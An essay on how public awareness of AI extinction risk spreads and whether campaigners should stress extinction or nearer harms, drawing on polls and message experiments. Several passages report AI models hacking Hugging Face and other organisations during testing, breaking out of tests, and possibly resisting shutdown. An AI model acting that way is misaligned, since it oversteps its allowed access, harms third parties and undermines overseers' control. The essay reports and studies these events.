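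When Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 election, they expected to find that the media influenced people directly, but voters mentioned conversations more often than newspapers or radio. Lazarsfeld concluded that ideas often travel in two steps, from the media to a few attentive people, whom he called opinion leaders, and from them to everybody else. Trippenbach and colleagues think this pattern may be one reason logical arguments about extinction haven't caught on.

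A person can learn from one friend that AI might end humanity, but may need to hear it from several people before repeating it at work. Damon Centola and Michael Macy use the term "complex contagion" for behaviour that people take up only after contact with several others who have done so. In an experiment published in 2010, Centola gave 1,528 volunteers anonymous online "health buddies" and sent them a message whenever a buddy joined a health forum. Some volunteers belonged to tight clusters, where a person's buddies were also each other's buddies, while others had buddies scattered at random. About 54 percent of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38 percent in the scattered ones. A cold would have spread faster through the scattered networks, because it needs only one contact.

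People can also learn about AI from direct experience, such as watching a chatbot do half their job or finding out that a company wants to build a data centre at the end of their road. Nobody can experience human extinction in advance, so experience can raise concern about it only indirectly, by making the early steps of the argument easier to believe or by making people dislike AI in general.

| Route | What we should see | Data that would show it |
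|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Salience rises within weeks of heavy coverage and fades afterwards | Weekly counts of articles about this risk, beside a weekly question about important problems |
| Opinion leaders | Attentive people change first and their friends change later | Repeated interviews that ask people whom they heard it from |
| Several believers | The idea spreads within workplaces and groups of friends but stalls between them | Surveys of whole groups, with a record of who talks to whom |
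| Direct experience | The people most exposed to AI change most, whatever news they follow | Surveys of the same people before and after they start using AI |

These routes can combine. A news story about the Riemann proof led Ruth to the interview, and she then tried to pass the argument on to a colleague, as an opinion leader would. The colleague joked about *The Terminator*, but might take the argument more seriously if her own sister brought it up a month later.

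### What a rising curve can show

The shape of the awareness curve may hint at how the idea spread. Let F be the share of people who think of AI unprompted. If people get the idea only from the news, a fixed proportion a of those who don't yet have it pick it up each month, so F rises by a(1 − F). If they get it only from one another, the monthly rise also depends on how many people already have it, so F rises by bF(1 − F), where b is a constant. The news curve climbs fastest at the start, while the word-of-mouth curve starts slowly and steepens.

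If we date the Observatory's 34 percent survey to August 2026, both curves can run from its 7 percent in December 2022 to that 34 percent when a is about 0.008 and b is about 0.044. We can then test the curves against the surveys in between.

| Survey | Observatory's result | News only | Word of mouth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 18% | 13% |
| December 2025 | 24% | 30% | 27% |

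The word-of-mouth model fits the two later results better and the news model fits the earliest better, but there are too few surveys, each with a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, to rule out either. The news model also assumes steady coverage, which is unrealistic. A burst of coverage in 2026 would steepen the curve just as conversation would, so the recent acceleration doesn't show that people have started talking to each other about AI risk.

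### What the news covers and what people search for

AI is in the news constantly, but much of the coverage is not about losing control of it. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British outlets in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

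Media coverage of AI mentioned danger more often after ChatGPT appeared. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that software detected language about danger, such as "risk" and "harm", in 44.8 percent of articles, up from 37.7 percent before. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common, so a reader could see many such articles without learning what the risks were.

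When news outlets specify the risk, it is usually a near-term one. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that outlets emphasised social, economic and environmental risks, with notable differences between countries. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of harm into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of the total. A theme's share can fall while the number of articles about it grows, so these figures don't measure how often people read about a particular danger.

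To test agenda setting, researchers would need to count only articles that discuss extinction or loss of control. The total volume of AI news is a poor substitute. In June 2025, after two and a half years of heavy coverage, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

They would also need a suitable question about how highly people rank AI among their worries. Gallup chose the 16 national worries listed in its March 2026 survey and didn't include AI, so respondents couldn't have picked it however worried they were. SmarterArticles still takes its absence as evidence that few people rank it highly.

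Search data have similar problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low up to 2025, despite the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, while stories of suicides linked to chatbots drew a lot of interest. Yet the share of people naming AI in the Observatory's surveys doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. Either people learned of the idea without searching for it, or they searched for something else, such as "superintelligence" or the name of a scientist they had seen on television. Search charts also usually show each term relative to the busiest point on the chart, so a term with thousands of searches can look close to zero beside a major news story.

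### Books, films and videos

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and made the *New York Times* bestseller list. Even a very successful book directly reaches only a small part of the population. The list doesn't show how many people read the book, but if 100,000 Americans bought it, a poll of 1,000 adults would include fewer than one buyer on average. Such a book can change national opinion only through reviews, interviews and conversations, or through a few readers who go on to do something unusual.

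Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation made headlines in September 2026, was one such reader. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school in Oxford, about ten years before he resigned. No poll taken when he read it could have detected its effect on him. A book can also influence a reader in unexpected ways. Sam Altman recommended *Superintelligence* in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI.

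Films usually reach more people, but a large audience doesn't guarantee a change in belief. Support for a nuclear freeze hardly moved after about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*. Trippenbach and colleagues list Al Gore's climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) among the films that succeeded in making an issue more salient, though it earned about $24 million at American cinemas, or very roughly one ticket for every 60 adults.

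The economist Grant Jacobsen measured that film's effect by comparing areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed it with areas further away. In the two months after its release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by 50 percent in the nearby areas relative to the others, although the two had followed similar patterns at other times. He found little evidence that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later. Researchers could use the same method to study a documentary about AI, comparing answers to a survey question instead of purchases of carbon offsets.

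Online videos are harder to study because they come out everywhere at once. 80,000 Hours' video about the *AI 2027* scenario has millions of views, but a view can last half an hour or a few seconds, and some people watch twice. People who choose a long video about superintelligence may also be half persuaded already, like the audience at Harvard. To learn whether the video changed anyone's mind, a researcher would have to pay a random group to watch it.

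### The summer and autumn of 2026

The events of 2026 look like a natural test of how awareness spreads. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that during a test its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during testing. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

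On 8 September Coxon, who was 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Colleagues still at Anthropic then backed him. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. On 17 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, as PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reports.

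The table shows how the main polls fit around these events.

| Poll | When | What had happened by then | Earlier result to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, causes of extinction | Published by 30 August | Probably the July disclosures | December 2025 |
| Politico, risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | The disclosures and Coxon's post | None reported |
| Quinnipiac University, harm in daily life | Released 30 September | Probably all of these events | March 2026 |

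Coxon can't have caused the ten-point rise between the Observatory's two surveys, because the Observatory published the result before he resigned. Its author suspects that faster AI progress and what he calls the "rogue AI summer" caused the rise, but presents this as a personal feeling. The July disclosures may have contributed, though a good deal else happened in the eight months between the surveys. In February 2026, for example, an essay warning about AI was viewed 85 million times, and fears about AI and jobs shook the stock market, according to Intelligibberish's *The Week AI Fear Went Mainstream* (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) described Coxon's post as the first AI warning to go truly mainstream.

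A single poll can't show whether the September alarm raised public concern. SmarterArticles says it did, citing Politico's finding that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, but the figure might have been the same in August. Quinnipiac University compared its results with an earlier poll and found little change. However, its question was about daily life, so opinion about extinction could still have changed.

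#### A hundred million views

The number of views is also a poor guide to the number of people persuaded. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. Many of Coxon's readers also live outside the United States. Suppose 50 million of the roughly 270 million American adults saw the post, and it raised their estimates of the risk by 1.3 points on average, as AI Impacts' short arguments did. The national average would rise by about 0.24 points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Even if the post worked as well as the Observatory's articles and videos appeared to, it would raise the national average by only about 1.3 points.

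Any large effect must therefore have come from what followed, such as news stories, politicians' statements and conversations. *America's great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes worries boiling over in offices and around dinner tables. The two-step theory would predict this, but nobody seems to have measured how many such conversations took place.

Some of the coverage was hostile. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and argues that the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from the failure of government regulators. Readers of an article like this still learn that some people expect AI to end humanity, so it could raise unprompted awareness of the risk while lowering belief in it.

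The political divide hints that concern spread through opinion leaders rather than through news coverage alone. Conservatives also had access to the news. Two days after Coxon resigned, Fox News Radio broadcast an interview with him, which Markey (2026) introduces in *One on One* as an alarm from someone who helped build the technology. If coverage alone raised concern, it should have risen among conservatives as it did among liberals. Opinion leaders, however, were divided. SmarterArticles reports that President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, while Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a bill to ban superintelligence. But no poll separates the days before Coxon's post from the days after it.

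#### Why this warning and not an earlier one?

Coxon's warning wasn't new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had prepared the audience. Opposition to them first became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of Americans were worried about rising electricity rates. If so, direct experience made people receptive to a warning about something they hadn't experienced. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* argues that higher prices could do even more than data centres to turn voters against AI, because data centres affect only some places.

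The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit every case. Sharma resigned in the same month that the February essay drew 85 million views, so an audience for warnings about AI already existed, yet his post reached relatively few people. His warning that "the world is in peril" was also vaguer than saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Other writers emphasise who was speaking. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found the agreement of Anthropic's current staff more shocking than the resignation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Each of these explanations could be right, but there have been too few resignations, with too many differences between them, to tell which.

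Luck may have played a large part in Coxon's post going viral. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. They divided some of the participants into eight separate groups, each of which saw only its own download counts. The same song could be a hit in one group and do badly in another, although the best songs rarely failed completely.

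Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an information cascade, in which people copy others instead of using their own judgment. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about whether a warning is sound, and each hunch is equally reliable. The first two people publicly say it is sound. The third person's hunch is that it isn't, but two hunches outweigh one, so she agrees with them. Everyone after her faces the same choice, so a million people could endorse the warning based on only two hunches. The warning could still be true, but the number of people repeating it adds very little evidence. Hubinger's agreement counts for more than a stranger's because he has seen the systems himself, though he and Coxon worked at the same company and may have the same blind spots.

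Warnings continued through the autumn. On 20 November, Kennedy (2026) reported an interview with Geoffrey Hinton for Channel 4 News in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Repeating Politico's poll question in the winter would help show whether September's level of concern lasted.

### Does using AI make people more worried?

If direct experience spreads concern, people who use AI most should be the most worried. This was true in an April 2023 YouGov poll, in which 63 percent of frequent users were worried, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI.

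Age accounts for part of this gap. In the same poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and older, and younger people use AI more. Suppose that 40 percent of frequent users were under 30 and 5 percent were 65 or older, while 10 percent of people who never used AI were under 30 and 35 percent were 65 or older. If 46 percent of the middle age group were concerned, age alone would produce concern of about 51 percent among frequent users and 42 percent among people who never used AI, which is 9 points of the actual 26-point gap. I've invented this age mix, but the real one would have to be very lopsided to explain the whole gap.

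Frequent users were about as concerned about nuclear weapons as people who never used AI (70 and 69 percent), so they weren't simply more anxious about everything. The similarity also makes it less likely that the gap in worry about AI came from careless respondents who say yes to every question. But the worry could have come before the use, if people tried AI because they had heard alarming things about it.

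National figures suggest that using AI doesn't make people much more worried about it. If frequent use made a person 26 percentage points more likely to be concerned, every ten-point rise in the share of frequent users should raise national concern by 2.6 points. Many more people use AI now than in April 2023, but national concern was about the same in spring 2026 as it was then. However, something else could have lowered concern over the same period, or later users may have reacted to AI differently from earlier ones.

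Newer survey results are also different, though the questions were about AI in general and not about extinction. Daily users were about as worried as everyone else in the Rutgers University poll, and heavy users were more optimistic than non-users in Annenberg's. Young people complicate this pattern because they are keen users, yet 55 percent of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI by mid-2026, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by SmarterArticles. That was the first majority Pew had found in that age group.

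These results are compatible if using AI mainly convinces people that it is powerful. Someone who believes that can both expect it to do the country a lot of good and take the risk of extinction more seriously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) claims that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively fear that it could destroy humanity. Working closely with AI may make people afraid of it, but some people were worried first and went to work on AI for that reason, and Coxon had read Bostrom's book long before he joined an AI company.

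Annenberg asked the same people twice about their AI use and their expectations, so it could use its existing data to check whether people who started using AI between the two surveys became more or less optimistic than those who didn't. Researchers could run a better test by giving a random half of a group of non-users a free AI subscription and some lessons, then asking everyone in the group about the risk of extinction six months later.

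## Should campaigners speak of extinction or of nearer harms?

Ruth wants to bring up AI with her colleague again. She could say that AI might soon do the work of the front desk, or that it might end humanity. Campaigners face the same choice with a much larger audience, and they disagree about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, think campaigners should start with jobs and children. They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, officials and lobbyists settle it among themselves, and the technology industry has a powerful lobby. Campaigners therefore need many people to care, and people care most readily about harms they can picture. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Once politicians feel pressure to act, campaigners can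 ask for safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this strategy with environmentalism, which turned separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy into one cause.

ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think campaigners should say plainly that extinction is the danger. García Martínez warns that anyone who changes their message to please a listener will lose that listener's trust when the inconsistency shows. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gives three other reasons for bluntness: many organisations already offer a softened version, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and only the full message could persuade governments to take as drastic a step as MIRI wants, a worldwide halt to the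 development of the most advanced AI.

Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the philosopher David Thorstad have made versions of this argument. Mitchell said that dwelling on an existential threat "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* told people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly complains on behalf of poorer countries that wealthy people try to prevent future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

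Campaigners disagree about this partly because they want different policies. Protecting children is a good enough reason to require safety tests, so a campaigner who wants only that needn't mention extinction. A campaigner who wants to halt the most advanced AI worldwide probably does need to mention it, because few governments would agree to a halt just to save office jobs.

### The Seismic message test

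The main evidence for starting with jobs and children is a test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. It worked as follows:

1. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.
2. They recruited 1,063 Americans from online panels.
3. Each person saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.
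4. Each person did this 15 times, and so saw each message three or four times on average.
5. Trippenbach and colleagues weighted the answers to match the population, turned them into a score for each message, and averaged the scores by theme.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children scored very similarly, which suggests that the theme works however a campaigner words it. The paper's summary puts existential risk last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

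Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health. That is some evidence against the theory that people reject messages about extinction to avoid thinking about death, since these weapons could kill millions. People may prefer messages about dangers they can picture.

#### What a forced ranking can't show

The simplest way to score such a test is to count how often people picked a message as the most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as the least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 1,000 times, and people picked it as the most compelling 400 times and the least compelling 150 times, it would score 0.25. People pick one message of each kind from every set of four, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero, however good or bad the messages are. Some messages would therefore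 score highest even if none of them would move anybody to act.

A ranking of messages doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 percent of readers to sign a petition. A message about extinction would rank below it whether it led 11 percent to sign or none. The difference matters to a campaigner, because 11 percent might be plenty if those readers then asked for stronger laws.

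People in the test were also guessing what would move them, since it didn't ask them to sign anything. Their guesses about jobs look doubtful even given Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, where participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to them as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The test also did not measure whether a message changed anyone's beliefs, and beliefs might be a poor guide to action anyway. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models tried to change participants' opinions or get them to take a real action, such as signing a petition or giving to charity. In one case, the models raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no sign that what worked on opinions also worked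 on actions. Giving people information changed their opinions, but there was no evidence that it changed what they did.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One unpopular message about using AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A badly written message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

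Making a danger personal doesn't always help either. The personal stories in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments made two policy problems feel closer but strongly increased support for action on only one of them. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment with 1,654 participants in which some parents read a letter written as if by their own child in the future. The letter did no better than a plain factual report at increasing support for climate policies or willingness to donate. Parents may have had little left to learn about a subject as familiar as climate change, but the result is a reason not to assume that any message about children will work.

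### Did 2026 prove Seismic wrong?

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise the public, and that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with them. Later events are strong evidence against the second claim. Unprompted awareness in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys rose by ten points between December 2025 and the following summer. In September, Coxon's warning reached a very large audience. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

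The claim about mobilisation has held up better. People can see AI as a possible cause of extinction without acting on it, and in June few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Fear of extinction hasn't yet stopped anything on the scale that anger about data centres has. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had welcomed the industry, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict it.

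This supports starting with harms that people can see. It also exposes a weakness in the message test, which could have missed the best issue because it ranked only six themes and data centres were not among them.

#### Starting near and ending with catastrophe

Campaigners can talk about both. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe, and finished with six policies.

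In July, the script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these statements with the story of OpenAI's models breaking out of a test and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story, many were horrified by it, and the warning of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

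This is useful evidence that citing one real incident can work better than citing famous names, at least with conservatives. But Engagious reports no figures, and it changed other parts of the script too. In the August version, for example, it admitted that the danger sounds like Hollywood, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious also believed from the start that current problems had to come first, and it doesn't report trying any other order.

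Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants supported all six policies, including one that would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. This support strengthens the case for leaving extinction out, provided that campaigners want only policies like these.

### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in April 2025. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. Two of the experiments included only Americans, and the third had equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

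Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential danger. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing quality similar across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

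Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Participants in the first study rated AI's capability to cause each one, those in the second rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and those in the third rated all three. As intended, the headlines about existential danger raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

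| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Very unlikely |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | Yes |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | Yes |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | Yes |
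| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | Yes |

The last column corrects for the number of comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made, since a researcher who makes dozens will find a few differences by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and it disappeared when they repeated the question with a larger sample. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones.

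This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about other harms a few minutes later. But a rating scale doesn't make people choose between dangers, because they can give every one a ten. The Seismic test has the opposite problem, since it forces people to reject some messages even if all of them matter. Neither method tests what happens when voters consider only one AI issue in deciding whom to support, or when the news covers extinction every week for a year.

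The main result also does not show whether talking about immediate harms increases worry about extinction, reduces it or leaves it unchanged. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will eventually help with catastrophic risk, so campaigners who follow their advice need to know this. Data from the group that read only about immediate harms could help to answer the question.

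#### Governments and funders

The critics are concerned with how institutions divide their resources as well as with what individuals think. A regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both biased hiring software and superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

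The most careful treatment of this part of the argument is in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
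- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of the AI people use now.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harm. They find little support for most of these claims. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, even though they usually play down the dangers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

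Funders also continued to support work on present harms. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than any of its previous grants to the group. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on such problems. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has since said he was wrong about the argument that warnings of extinction distract individuals and governments from present harms.

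At the Bletchley summit in 2023, three of the four discussions of risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, which is some evidence that it draws attention away from nearer harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. They also grant that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from an AI system's training data may do nothing to keep the system under control. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a critic might want an independent assessment.

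Nobody can observe how much governments and foundations would have done about present harms if the extinction statement had never appeared. Their attention to those harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. So although the distraction argument is now much weaker as a claim about ordinary people, it may still be right about institutions, though there is little evidence for it.

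### What each approach could cost

A campaigner who talks about children but worries mainly about extinction may be found out. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy, including the hope that laws prompted by suicides linked to chatbots will later help against catastrophe, so an opponent only has to quote it. A parent who joined a campaign to protect teenagers might reasonably feel used. But starting with children doesn't have to be dishonest. Ruth worries about both her job and extinction, and if she mentions her job first and the rest when her colleague asks, she hasn't hidden anything.

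Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks a softened message fails even when nobody finds out that it was softened. His example, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, is a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argues that politicians took it for ordinary business regulation, and that somebody who truly feared for everyone's life would ask for more than a yearly report. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

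Soares's other evidence is the response to his book. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. That is impressive, but when he wrote, no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. MIRI itself expects to lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt.

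Another danger of starting with nearer harms is that the campaign wins action on them and goes no further. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that politicians might respond with age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public and do nothing about loss of control. Even an independent audit might be harder to extend to loss of control than they hope, because an auditor who checks how a chatbot talks to an unhappy teenager learns very little about whether a more capable system would resist being switched off. But a later government could still use the inspectors and legal powers, which is perhaps the best argument for starting with nearer harms.

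The most predictable risk of speaking about extinction is looking wrong. Evan Hubinger's warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade could be sound and still look like a false alarm, because it leaves a 90 percent chance that extinction won't happen by then. Coxon's warning could look wrong sooner, because he spoke of the next five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that a constant focus on the end of the world has already made AI's real harms worse. Campaigners can reduce the risk of looking wrong by giving a probability and explaining what would change their minds, though headlines tend to leave both out.

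Listeners may also suspect that a warning of extinction is a marketing trick. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's statement as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, is similarly suspicious of the companies' motives, as is Gebru, interviewed in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, objects that no sensible company tells customers its product might kill them. The suspicion falls mostly on people who work for AI companies, so independent campaigners have less to fear from it.

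Fatalism seems to be a smaller problem than people often assume. One study found that Americans who believe the end of the world is near are more supportive of drastic measures, and in Johanna's experiment the most frightening article increased support for a pause the most. But neither study followed people for long, and people who want a pause today might give up hope after a year of bad news.

Saying nothing about extinction also has a drawback, because if the risk is real, a public that has heard only about jobs will be poorly prepared to judge it. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. ControlAI has started paying popular video makers to tell people about the risk of extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one such video got 1.6 million views, while the videos on ControlAI's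 own channel had received about 8,000 in total in 2025 and 2026. The channel's figures show how hard it is for a campaign group to reach people directly, whatever its message.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would measure what people do after they receive a message, compare it with what they would have done otherwise, and check again later. Researchers could randomly assign Americans to read about one of the following:

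- jobs and children
- extinction
- jobs and children, then extinction
- extinction, then jobs and children
- something unrelated to AI

Each group would need many different texts, perhaps ten on each subject, so that one good or bad piece of writing couldn't decide the result. Participants could then sign three separate, real petitions for age limits on chatbots, independent safety tests and a ban on superintelligence. They would also divide $100 of imaginary public money between present and future harms. A month later, in what looked like a separate survey, the researchers would ask them to name the country's most important problems.

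If Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy is right, reading about jobs and children should produce the most signatures for safety tests as well as for age limits. If it helped only with age limits, the hoped-for benefit for catastrophic risk would look doubtful. If MIRI's strategy is right, only the people who read about extinction should sign for a ban in large numbers. If the distraction argument is right, those readers should also take money away from present harms. To measure the loss of trust from concealment, the researchers could tell half of those who read only about jobs and children that the organisation behind the text is mainly worried about extinction, and ask everyone in the group how far they trust it.

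If 10 percent of the control group signed a petition, the study would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 13 percent. That is about 9,000 in total, fewer people than took part in the experiments Tappin reports.

None of this would show how governments divide their attention. But ControlAI could study lawmakers by tossing a coin before each briefing to decide whether to open with extinction or with harm to children. It could then record which lawmakers signed its statement and which subjects they raised in debates over the following year. With 140 briefings, it could reliably detect only a large difference in signing rates, such as 40 percent after one opening and 63 percent after the other.
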